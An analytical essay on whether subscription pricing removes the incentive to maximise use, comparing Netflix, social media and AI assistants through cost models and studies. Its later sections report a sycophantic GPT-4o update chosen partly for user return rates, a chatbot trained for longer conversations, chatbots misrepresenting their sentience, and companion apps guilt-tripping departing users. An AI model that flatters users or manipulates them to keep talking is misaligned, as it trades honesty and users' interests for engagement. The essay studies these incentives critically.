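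*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief that revisits the experiment, puts the total loss at about $20.3 billion a year across American social media users. It compares this with estimates that individual platforms provide benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year. People can therefore gain a great deal from a service and still use it more than they would like, which the argument from free cancellation doesn't account for.

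The 31% doesn't apply to Netflix, which wasn't one of the six apps. But before the experiment, the same people said how much they would ideally change their use of many kinds of apps. They most wanted to cut their use of those six apps, along with games, messaging and video streaming. The largest desired cut by far was for Facebook, at 22% on average, while people wanted to spend slightly more time on music and podcasts.

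One advantage of this comparison is that the same people judged both kinds of service. But people who didn't use an app counted as wanting no change, so widely used apps could score higher. Facebook was especially likely to, because the researchers recruited everyone through ads on Facebook and Instagram. The question also covered only phone use, so it left out Netflix on television.

Another survey question covered activities that people did too much or too little. Social media and smartphone use were among the top five, along with exercise, saving for retirement and healthy eating. Watching television and playing video games ranked lower. This fits the idea that people regret feeds more than shows, although television includes channels with ads.

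The 2026 brief also suggests calling a feature addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it, and merely engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time. By this standard, Netflix's autoplay may be addictive for some people and engaging for others, since users who tried going without it disagreed about whether they wanted it back.

### What people regret

*What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2024) examined regret in more detail. For a week, an app on each of 17 Android users' phones took a screenshot every five seconds. At the end of each day, the users marked which sessions they regretted. An AI model then sorted 34,313 social media screenshots by activity, agreeing with human raters about 79% of the time.

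People regretted social media more than their other phone use. On social media, they were most likely to regret looking at comments and posts that an algorithm recommended. When they opened an app to communicate with someone, they ended up doing something else more than 60% of the time, and they regretted those sessions slightly more.

The study compares different activities in the same people, and daily reviews rely less on memory than a survey about the past month. But 17 people is a very small sample, and "other phone use" covers far more than subscriptions. The study also can't show that the recommended posts caused the regret, because people may turn to them when they are already bored or avoiding something.

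Researchers disagree about how much the length of a session matters. Guo and colleagues found that it helped predict regret. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) describes an earlier study of 86,402 app sessions in which length predicted neither how meaningful nor how problematic a session felt. Users' reasons for opening the app predicted both, and habitual use felt worse than use for a purpose.

If that is right, hours are a poor measure of harm on any service. Someone who opens Netflix to watch the next episode of a series has a purpose, and may not regret spending two hours there. Opening it out of boredom is more like scrolling a feed, and many of the Netflix users Schaffner and colleagues interviewed started watching because they were bored.

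### Binge-watching and sleep

Hastings said Netflix competes with sleep, so lost sleep is an obvious harm to check. *Binge-Watching and Mental Health Problems*, a 2022 review, combined five studies of binge-watching and insomnia. It found a weak relationship of 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.30), on a scale similar to a correlation. A correlation of that size accounts for less than 3% of the differences in insomnia between people. The studies varied widely, and the relationship was stronger during the COVID-19 pandemic (0.32) than before it (0.11).

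*Binge-watching and gender-specific effects on academic, social, and mental well-being*, a 2025 study of 2,267 children and adolescents, classified nearly half of them as binge-watchers. After adjusting for other differences, it found that binge-watchers reported more depression, anxiety, stress and loneliness. Boys who binge-watched also slept worse, but girls who did showed no clear difference.

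None of these relationships shows that binge-watching causes the problem. People who can't sleep may put on another episode, and lonely people may watch more because they have fewer plans. *‘This is the last episode’* (Alfonsi, Varallo and colleagues, 2022) compared 253 good sleepers with 209 poor ones and described the existing evidence on sleep quality as "scarce and inconsistent".

Evidence on regret has a similar weakness. *Understanding the Phenomenon of Binge-Watching*, a 2020 review, reports regret, guilt and loss of self-control among people who binge-watch excessively. These are the viewers most likely to have such problems, so we can't infer from the findings how a typical subscriber feels about an extra hour. These viewers may also be using free services with ads.

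The evidence for social media is stronger because Allcott and colleagues ran a randomized experiment on people's use. Both the limits and the payments made people less likely to report losing sleep because of their phones. The payments also improved overall well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, a small effect that came mainly from better concentration. The limits had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. Neither clearly changed happiness, depression or anxiety.

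The better evidence of harm from social media therefore doesn't mean that it harms sleep more than Netflix does. To compare them fairly, researchers would randomly split people from the same population into two groups, then pay one to cut back on social media and the other to cut back on Netflix by the same number of hours.

### What people would need to be paid to give it up

Researchers can put a value on a service, even a free one, by asking people how much money they would need to give it up. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, asked thousands of American internet users whether they would give up one category of service for a year for a given sum. They varied the sum from person to person to estimate the payment that half of people would accept.

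| Category | Median payment for a year without it, 2017 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Video, such as Netflix and YouTube | $1,173 | $940 to $1,490 |
| Social media | $322 | $240 to $432 |
| Music | $168 | $129 to $217 |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that people who paid for video typically spent $120 to $240 a year, so the median user valued video at five to ten times that amount. This supports the case for subscriptions, but the surveys didn't separate paid video from free video with ads.

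Nobody in the larger survey received the money or lost access, so the answers are rough. In a separate experiment on Facebook users, the researchers did carry out some people's choices, and the median user wanted $37.76 to give up Facebook for a month. At that rate, a year would come to $453, more than the figure for all social media in the table. The groups differed, since the larger survey wasn't limited to Facebook users, but the gap is a reason not to rely on exact amounts.

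Each person in the table's surveys also answered only one question, so the values for video and social media came from different people. In another experiment, people chose repeatedly between different goods and sums of money. The resulting values correlated at 0.91 with those from the single questions, which makes the ranking more convincing than the dollar figures.

We can use the figures for a rough comparison of value per hour. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the average user spent 50 minutes a day on Facebook and Instagram. If the median person spent that long on all social media, an hour of it was worth about $1.06. An hour of video was worth more than that unless the median person watched over three hours a day.

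However, this is the average value of an hour, and engagement optimization adds hours beyond those people would have used anyway. People who gave up 56 minutes of social media a day for $2.50 an hour valued that time at less than $2.50 an hour, whatever they would have charged to quit completely. Offering streaming subscribers a similar payment to cut back would reveal more about the value of the extra hours than asking how much they would need to be paid to give up streaming for a year.

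### Feeds and finished works

The comparisons suggest that people regret an hour of streaming less than an hour on a social media feed, and regret an hour of music least. They don't measure harm per hour directly, and they can't show that the subscription fee explains the difference, because Netflix and Instagram differ in many ways besides how they earn money.

Netflix mostly shows films and series, which eventually end, whereas a feed can continue for as long as someone scrolls. Netflix viewers also don't post for an audience, so they have no likes to check. And they don't read comments from strangers, which were among the things people in Guo and colleagues' study regretted most.

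Friends also make a feed harder to leave. A 2026 brief by Allcott and colleagues describes research by Bursztyn and others in which social media users seemed to benefit when the researchers considered each person's use separately. The overall effect became negative once the researchers counted the harm to people who stay off the platforms. Some users may therefore stay on a platform they wish didn't exist, because they would miss out if they left alone. People may feel some pressure to keep Netflix because others talk about a popular series, but they can stop watching without losing a way to reach their friends.

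Online games can have these features even when players pay by subscription. World of Warcraft has no ending, and players who leave may let down their guild. The World Health Organization recognizes gaming disorder as a medical condition, and the disorder's name refers to the activity rather than to how players pay for it. In these respects, a subscription game can resemble Instagram more than it resembles Netflix.

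## Apply the test to AI assistants: how their income depends on use

OpenAI and Anthropic sell monthly subscriptions, as Netflix does, but most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for each use, and OpenAI also sells ads. An extra conversation can therefore make a company money or lose it money, depending on the user.

### Who pays and who sees ads

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in an interview that businesses and consumers each contributed about half (孙, 2026, *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*). Nearly 100 million people paid for ChatGPT, about 8.5% of its 1.2 billion weekly users. If almost all of these subscribers are consumers, each brought in roughly $17 a month.

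In January 2026 OpenAI announced ads for ChatGPT's free plan and its lowest-cost paid plan, Go, according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*. Go subscribers therefore pay every month and can still see ads. By the end of August, ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Friar later put the rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after a spike on Cyber Monday. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) questions whether that rate will last. Two billion dollars is about 5% of OpenAI's annualized third-quarter revenue, close to the 6% of revenue that Netflix expected from ads in 2026.

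Anthropic has a different mix of income. It earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 79% from customers who pay by use and 21% from subscriptions, according to Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*. It has never sold an ad, and its stock market filing gives no sign that it plans to, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. Forrester doubts that Anthropic will stay ad-free, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, changed his mind about ads. Reed Hastings did the same at Netflix.

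Microsoft has shown ads in its Copilot assistant since September 2023, and Google began testing them in AI Mode, its conversational search, in May 2025.

### What a conversation costs

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes what it costs to serve a subscriber, but we can roughly estimate it from Anthropic's prices. Anthropic charges business customers by the token, a piece of text that is usually shorter than a word. Its Opus 5.5 model costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million tokens written.

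In a hypothetical conversation with five 200-token questions and five 500-token answers, the model rereads the whole conversation before each answer, so it reads 8,000 tokens in total and writes 2,500. At list prices, this comes to 8.2 cents.

Anthropic's own cost is presumably lower. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent 58 cents on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue, including computing it didn't use to serve customers. The examples below assume serving costs half the list price, or about 4 cents a conversation.

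Coding agents cost much more because they read many files and check their work repeatedly. If an agent reads 500,000 tokens and writes 30,000 to finish a task, the list price is $2.60, and half of that is $1.30. One such task costs as much as 32 conversations. Anthropic charges less for text that the model has already read, so the true cost could be lower.

### Light and heavy subscribers

The lifetime-value formula, which divides monthly profit by monthly churn, works for assistants if we measure use in conversations or tasks instead of hours. The table uses the $20 monthly price of Claude Pro, Anthropic's basic paid plan for individuals. No company has published how churn varies with use of its assistant, so we reuse the invented curve from the streaming example, in which churn falls from 10% toward 2% as use rises.

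| | Light chat user | Heavy chat user | Heavy coding user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use per month (assumed) | 5 conversations | 200 conversations | 30 coding tasks |
| Cost of each (assumed) | $0.04 | $0.04 | $1.30 |
| Monthly churn (assumed) | 6.9% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Monthly profit | $19.80 | $12.00 | −$19.00 |
| Lifetime value | $289 | $600 | −$792 |
| Effect of one more use a month | +$20 | −$2 | −$68 |

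The company clearly profits when a light user has more conversations. A sixth conversation each month costs the company four cents and adds $20 to her lifetime value, and it would still be profitable if conversations cost nearly a dollar each. The claim that a subscription company has no incentive to increase use is therefore wrong in her case, as it was for Netflix.

Heavy chat users are worth twice as much as lighter users, but they are already so unlikely to cancel that more conversations only add to the company's costs. The company wants to keep them subscribed but has no financial reason to make them talk longer.

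A heavy coding user costs the company more than she pays, so keeping her subscribed adds to its loss every month. A streaming service rarely faces this problem, because each hour of viewing costs it a cent and nobody can watch enough hours in a month to use up a $15 fee.

### Usage limits

Companies can avoid such losses by limiting use. If the plan allowed ten coding tasks a month, the heavy coding user would cost $13 and leave a profit of $7. On the same curve, her churn would double to 4.9%, but her lifetime value would rise from −$792 to $142.

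The company would profit even more if she moved to a more expensive plan. Anthropic sells Max plans with higher allowances for $100 or $200 a month. At $100, it would make a profit of $61 a month on her 30 tasks, and she would be worth about $2,500. A task that loses money on the basic plan can therefore be profitable if it brings her closer to a limit and persuades her to upgrade. Sacra notes that Anthropic also sells subscribers extra use beyond their plan's limits, much as Microsoft planned to do with cloud gaming.

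Anthropic has had to adjust these limits. It announced that from June 15, 2026, automated use of Claude through developer tools would draw on a separate monthly credit at full list prices, while ordinary chats would stay within the subscription. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns customers and investors in the filing about changing usage limits. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst named Rolfes predicts that charging by use will replace subscriptions.

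A shortage of computing power makes heavy use even more expensive. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), OpenAI's finance chief calls computing power "the scarcest resource in AI" and says that more of it would have brought in customers and revenue faster. If a company's servers are full, a subscriber's conversation may displace one that a business would have paid 8.2 cents for. The subscriber's conversation then costs the company 8.2 cents in lost income instead of four cents.

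Anthropic seems to have been in a similar position in late 2026. It blamed a fall in its third-quarter profit margin mainly on $5 billion of short-term computing bought at higher prices. An extra conversation then probably cost the company more than the average one.

### Customers who pay for each use

When a customer pays by the token, one more conversation brings in 8.2 cents and, on the same assumption, costs the company about four. Each conversation adds the same profit however many the customer has already had, so charging by use gives a company the kind of incentive that ads give Meta.

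Growth in use has increased Anthropic's revenue. Sacra puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. That growth far outweighed price cuts, which Anthropic estimated reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

But these businesses get a bigger bill when they run another task, which gives them a reason to ask whether the extra use was worth it. A flat fee gives a Netflix member no such reason, because another episode adds nothing to the bill. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organizations have already cut back because of the cost.

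This check is weaker when an employer pays and an employee decides how much to use. On Anthropic's plan for large organizations, the employer pays a fee for each seat plus list prices for usage. Rijo reports that people who don't code average less than $75 a month on this plan. That may be too little for their employers to look closely at what any one of them does.

### Free users and ads

A free user costs the company money until she subscribes or sees enough ads. If the company gives her a cheaper model that costs two cents per conversation, and she has 20 conversations a month, she costs $4.80 a year. If a new subscriber is worth $289, like the light user above, serving her is profitable when her chance of subscribing within the year is above 1.7%.

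One more conversation pays for itself if it raises that chance by one in 14,000. A company therefore has a strong reason to get free users to rely on its assistant, even if it never sells an ad. But a free plan that met all their needs would leave them no reason to pay. OpenAI gained about 22 million paying users and 200 million free ones in the third quarter of 2026, but many of the new subscribers may have used the free version for years.

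Ads bring in much less per conversation than a subscription could. At $2 billion a year, ChatGPT's ads earn about $1.80 annually from each of the 1.1 billion weekly users who don't pay. For a user who has 20 conversations a month, that is about three quarters of a cent per conversation, less than the assumed cost of two cents.

Individual conversations differ widely from the average, though. Most involve nothing to advertise, while one about which laptop to buy could earn far more than it costs. Friar similarly writes that relevant options have real value to people who are close to a decision. Ads therefore give OpenAI more reason to want conversations about shopping than to want more conversations in general.

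On a paid plan with ads, the ad income from a conversation is subtracted from its cost in the lifetime-value formula. If a conversation costs four cents and earns one cent from ads, its net cost is three cents. If ads earned more than four cents, the company would profit from another conversation even with a subscriber who was certain to stay.

### A model of ads against subscriptions

*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* examines how a company should treat people who haven't subscribed yet. In its model, a user asks one question in each period, and the company gives her a free answer either with an ad or without one. She then uses the answer or turns to something else, such as a rival assistant. If the answer is worth *v* to her and the alternative is worth *v*₀, she uses the answer with probability

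*P* = e^*v* / (e^*v* + e^*v*₀)

An answer costs the same to produce with or without an ad, but only an answer with an ad earns money immediately. Each ad-free answer a user uses adds to her experience of the assistant, which makes her more likely to return, and once she has enough experience, she subscribes. Ads make her less likely to return, though they can also annoy her into subscribing sooner.

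Let *R* be what the ad earns if she uses the answer, *β* the weight the company gives to the next period, and *F* and *A* her expected future value after an ad-free answer and after one with an ad. The company does best to show the ad when

*PR* ≥ *β*(*F* − *A*)

Suppose an ad-free answer makes a free user 0.01 percentage points more likely to become a subscriber worth $289. Ignoring other effects, that increase is worth 2.9 cents to the company, so it should show an ad only if it expects the ad to earn at least that much.

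The rule favors showing ads on questions that advertisers pay a lot for, and leaving them out for people who dislike ads. Costs matter most when a user is about to subscribe. If free users cost more to serve, the company has more reason to move her to a paid plan, so it leaves out the ad. If subscribers cost more to serve, she will be less profitable once she pays, so the company has more reason to show the ad.

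In a simulation with 500 users over 20 periods, a company that always showed ads earned more at first but lost users and gained fewer subscribers. A company that never showed ads had the highest retention and the most subscribers, but also the highest initial cost. The best policy fell between the two. Dropping ads later didn't recover the gains from leaving them out from the start.

Some of the paper's results follow directly from its assumptions. It assumes that only ad-free answers build experience, so in its model a helpful answer with an ad beside it does nothing to win a subscriber. The paper also finds that stronger competition leads to fewer ads, but it gets this result by assuming that the long-term advantage of ad-free answers persists as rivals improve.

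OpenAI might lose fewer users by showing ads than the simulation implies. In Forrester's poll of 409 people who use AI assistants or similar services, 83% said they would keep using free versions with ads, and only 6% said they would switch to a paid plan. However, these are stated intentions from an online panel that doesn't represent the population.

The model is much less informative about people who already pay. In the main version they never leave, so the company gains nothing by pleasing them. An extension lets them cancel, but everyone still asks one question per period. The model can therefore show when a company would rather have a subscription than an ad, but not whether the company would want a subscriber to ask ten questions instead of five.

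### Where the comparison with streaming holds

People can pay for ChatGPT or Claude by the month and cancel at any time, as with Netflix, but they can also forget to cancel. A subscriber who no longer uses her $20 plan and thinks about it in 18% of months, the average Einav and colleagues estimated for other services, is worth $111 to the company. A reminder that would bring her back only as a light user, worth $289, needs at least a 38% chance of success to be worth sending.

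Switching is easy too. Someone can ask Claude and ChatGPT the same question and see which answer is better. Sacra reports that companies often use both and shift work between them as new models come out. This resembles the music business, where rivals offer nearly the same songs. Easy switching pushes each company to make its assistant useful, but also to make it the one people open first.

Retention is as hard to measure for an assistant as for a film service. Suppose monthly churn is 5% and a change to the assistant lowers it to 4.95%. A one-month test would need about 3 million subscribers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. ChatGPT has enough subscribers to run a few tests of this size at once, but a smaller service doesn't. Companies of either size have a reason to use a proxy metric, such as messages sent or days of use, which carries the same risks that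 Netflix ran into when it counted hours.

### Where it breaks

Each answer costs an AI company money, which weakens its incentive to increase use, especially among its heaviest users. Netflix can encourage everyone to watch more at almost no cost. An AI company with flat-fee plans gains from encouraging light users to use its assistant more, but may lose money if it also encourages heavy users.

Many people use assistants for work and can often check the result, for example by running a program or verifying a spreadsheet's totals. Someone who spends an evening with a coding agent and ends up with broken software knows the time was wasted, whereas a viewer may not be sure whether a fourth episode was worth watching. This gives companies an incentive to make assistants useful, because people are unlikely to renew after hours of use that produce nothing. The incentive is weaker for tasks such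 as summarizing a long contract, where checking the answer can take as long as doing the work.

An assistant's best answer may also be its shortest, because settling a question in one exchange instead of four saves the user time. A film, by contrast, would disappoint viewers if it ended after five minutes. With the token counts assumed above, one exchange costs the company about half a cent and four cost three cents. Under a flat fee, the company therefore saves about 2.5 cents by answering well the first time.

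If the customer pays by the token, the company makes about 2.5 cents less profit when its assistant answers well the first time. Charging by use rewards long-winded answers and unnecessary steps, at least until the customer compares the bill with a rival's. Message counts have the same flaw as a measure of usefulness, since they rise when people have to ask again. A company would learn more about how useful its assistant is by tracking whether people return on other days with new problems.

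Of the differences between assistants and other subscription services, the assistant's ability to talk strengthens the incentive most. Netflix can start the next episode, but it can't change the script to keep a particular viewer watching. An assistant can end each answer with a question, offer to do one more thing, praise the user's idea or express regret when she says goodbye. This requires no new content and adds only a few tokens. An assistant could also do it selectively, with light users who seem about to leave.

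People can also turn to an assistant when they are vulnerable. Friar writes that people have used ChatGPT to understand health symptoms and to think more clearly when "tired, stressed, or unsure". Many of the viewers Schaffner and colleagues interviewed turned to Netflix in a similar mood, but a film can't reply to them. An assistant's reply may help a great deal, and it may also make someone come back for reassurance they don't need.

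Memory makes this incentive stronger, especially early on. Assistants can remember a user's projects and preferences, so someone who leaves after a year has to explain them again to a new one. Suppose one more conversation this month gives the assistant enough information to lower a light user's churn permanently from 6.85% to 6.8%. That conversation costs four cents and adds about $2 to her lifetime value. Memory can also improve later answers, so a higher renewal rate may reflect either a more useful product or one that is harder to leave.

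Friar writes that as AI systems "move from novelty to habit", people use them more deeply and persistently, and that this predictable use strengthens the platform's economics. She is writing about paid work as well as private chats, and she doesn't say that an individual subscriber's extra messages raise profit. But she values habit for the same reason that Netflix and Peloton gave for tracking use.

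### What happens as costs fall

Assistants differ from streaming mainly in their high costs, and those costs are falling. OpenAI cut prices aggressively in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic says customers pay about 40% less per task with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5. A company can cut its prices without cutting its costs, but Friar says OpenAI can already deliver some useful answers for cents per million tokens.

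The table shows how much use would be most profitable from one subscriber on the $20 plan, with the same invented churn curve.

| Most profitable use per month | At the assumed cost | If costs fall 40% | If costs fall 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 52 | 57 | 76 |
| Coding tasks | 2 | 9 | 38 |

Conversations already cost the company so little that lower costs make little difference. The company wants most subscribers to chat more than a few times a week, but it stops gaining from extra use once their churn is nearly as low as it can go. For coding tasks, lower costs change the company's incentive. At current costs it would rather sell heavy users a bigger plan, while at lower costs it gains from use beyond one task a day.

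However, the cost of a task may not fall as fast as the cost of a token. Sacra points out that longer agent tasks use more computing power per user even as models become more efficient. If tokens become 90% cheaper but an agent uses ten times as many, each task costs the same and the company still needs usage limits.

Cheaper answers would change the free plan more. An average conversation earns three quarters of a cent from ads, which is less than its assumed cost of two cents. If the cost fell by 90%, to a fifth of a cent, that conversation would make a profit even if the user never subscribed, and so would each additional conversation that earned as much.

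## Check what AI companies measure and train on

A flat fee gives an AI company a reason to bring light users back, but little reason to keep heavy users talking. Whether OpenAI and Anthropic act on that incentive depends on how they train their assistants and choose which versions to release. They have published less about this than Netflix has.

### What the companies say they measure

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It says that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. But OpenAI also tracks whether people return "daily, weekly, or monthly", which it takes as evidence that ChatGPT is useful, and it expects people whom ChatGPT helps to "subscribe for the long haul".

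Return visits measure engagement and are also close to retention. Netflix counted hours watched because it expected them to predict who would stay subscribed. OpenAI rejects time spent as a measure of success but still connects use to renewal.

Whether a company counts messages or days changes which users look most active. If one person sends 40 messages on a single Sunday and another sends one message on each of 20 days, the first is twice as active by messages, but the second is 20 times as active by days. Counting days is better than counting messages because it gives the company no reason to drag out a conversation. But the company still can't tell someone who returns with new problems from someone who returns every night for the same reassurance.

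OpenAI already had evidence that frequent use can be a bad sign. In late 2024, it worked with MIT researchers on a study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation. Lonely or troubled people may use ChatGPT more, so this doesn't show that heavy use harmed them. The researchers also tested an engaging voice, instructed to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating", and a neutral one, instructed to be "formal, composed, and efficient" (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that voice mode made no difference.

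Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, was more specific about his priorities in BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), a March podcast interview. The host asked him to divide 100 points among measures such as users, subscribers and engagement. Turley put them all on long-term retention, meaning whether people still come back three months later, and said revenue follows from it. He also said that OpenAI looks at weekly users and that no single number is enough to optimize for. Three months is long enough to catch some problems that a two-week test misses, but Netflix's managers could have given much the same answer in 2015.

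*Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic's February 2026 case against advertising, argues that even ads kept separate from Claude's answers would create an incentive to optimize for how long people use Claude and how often they return. It says these measures may conflict with being helpful, because the most useful conversation might be short. OpenAI, by contrast, treats return visits as a sign of usefulness.

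Anthropic says it earns its revenue from enterprise contracts and paid subscriptions. Both can reward return visits, as ads do, but the post doesn't discuss this. The post's argument is much stronger on product recommendations, where an advertiser could profit from changing an answer and a subscriber couldn't. The post also doesn't mention which measures Anthropic uses to choose between versions of Claude.

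### Guidelines on reliance

Both companies publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its document, the Model Spec, around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). An assistant that encouraged people to ask it about every small decision would violate that value. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

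In October 2025, OpenAI made emotional reliance on AI one of three focuses of its safety work, alongside self-harm and conditions such as psychosis. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI defines this reliance as signs of an unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. OpenAI said that in its own evaluations, an updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards.

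One of OpenAI's sample answers shows how hard it is to separate supporting users from encouraging engagement. When a user says they prefer talking to ChatGPT, the model says it is there to add to the good things people provide, not replace them, and then asks what makes talking to it feel easier or better than talking to people. Platformer pointed out that this question invites the user to keep chatting and pay ChatGPT a compliment.

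Anthropic trains Claude using a document called Claude's Constitution, which includes being genuinely helpful as a core principle. In its post about ads, Anthropic suggests that a helpful answer may settle a request without prompting further conversation.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models can behave differently. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, when the company released a version of GPT-4o that became notorious for it.

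### How a sycophantic version of ChatGPT won its tests

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more sycophantic. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

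ChatGPT had no ads at the time, which makes this the closest AI counterpart to Netflix's behavior before 2022.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the new signal, combined with other changes, weakened the influence of the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

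A simplified version of the calculation shows how that can happen. Let *A* be a response's score on the main signal, *U* its score from user ratings and *w* the weight on those ratings. The total reward is

*R* = (1 − *w*)*A* + *wU*

Suppose an honest answer about the cafe scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If *w* is 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If *w* is 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Several small changes, each harmless alone, could push *w* above one third, where the flattering answer starts to win.

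Thumbs ratings measure approval, so training on them isn't in itself engagement optimization. But OpenAI also considered usage when it chose which version to release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report that engineers made many versions of the update, narrowed them to a handful that did best on intelligence and safety tests, and tried those on some users. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of a version called HH and were more likely to come back daily.

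OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. OpenAI's account agrees on the main points: some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and it released the model because users in the A/B test had responded well. OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things such tests measure, but doesn't mention daily return rates or how much they influenced the decision.

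The evidence that return rates helped HH win therefore comes from the employees' accounts. Those accounts are plausible because Turley told the newspaper that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. By April 2025, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure.

If the employees are right, OpenAI chose a model partly because it increased use, at a time when it sold no ads. This counts against the no-incentive claim. But users also preferred HH's answers, so OpenAI might have chosen it even without the figures on how often users returned. The episode also doesn't isolate the effect of subscription fees. Most ChatGPT users paid nothing, so OpenAI may have wanted more frequent use to attract investors and future subscribers as well as to keep existing ones. It may also have expected to sell ads eventually.

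In its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users in the A/B test had liked the GPT-4o update, but ChatGPT's most vocal users complained almost immediately. Low-quality posts on Facebook had also looked good at first, but the reaction to them came much more slowly.

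The version OpenAI restored was also too sycophantic, judging by Altman's complaint about "the last couple of" updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to lose that version's gains in math, science and coding. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced the default model with GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking.

In October 2025, when ChatGPT still had no ads, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. About two months earlier, OpenAI had said it didn't judge success by time spent. The goal is consistent with that statement, since people can come back more often for shorter visits, but it shows that return visits were a business target as well as a sign of usefulness.

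### Training a chatbot for longer conversations

Two years earlier, a smaller company, Chai Research, had openly trained for engagement in its app for chatting with AI characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. The company collected automatic signals from users' conversations and trained a second model to score possible replies by how engaging they were likely to be. The app then rejected low-scoring replies before users saw them.

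In Chai's A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, the method made conversations up to 70% longer and increased retention by more than 30%. A small effect per reply is enough to make conversations 70% longer. If a user has a 10% chance of stopping after each message, her conversations average ten messages. Cutting that chance to 5.9% raises the average to about 17.

The chatbot ran on GPT-J, a model far weaker than today's, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. But Chai, like Netflix, said it aimed to raise retention through engagement, and it could pursue that aim by changing what the chatbot wrote. The experiment doesn't show whether people stayed because conversations were longer or because the replies were better. It also doesn't show what a subscription alone would lead a company to do, since Chai carried ads and sold premium features when researchers examined it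 in 2025.

Chat logs suggest what a system trained this way might learn. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) compares the content of messages with how long conversations continued afterward. On average, conversations continued more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. The messages may not have caused the extra length, because people who are already absorbed may invite them. But a company that rewarded length would also reward these messages unless it excluded them.

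Companies can make the same choice without selling ads or subscriptions. *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy* (2025) describes a shopping assistant whose team wanted to increase the number of exchanges per session. In an A/B test, a version that asked shoppers more questions had longer conversations, but sales didn't rise significantly.

### What companion apps reply when users say goodbye

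Companion apps offer AI characters as friends, partners or confidants. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of them respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a character and then said goodbye. Two people judged the replies, 200 from each app, for emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty or ignoring the goodbye.

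| App | Carried ads | Sold premium features | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | Yes | 59% |
| Talkie | Yes | Yes | 57% |
| Replika | No | Yes | 31% |
| Character.ai | No | Yes | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | No | 0% |

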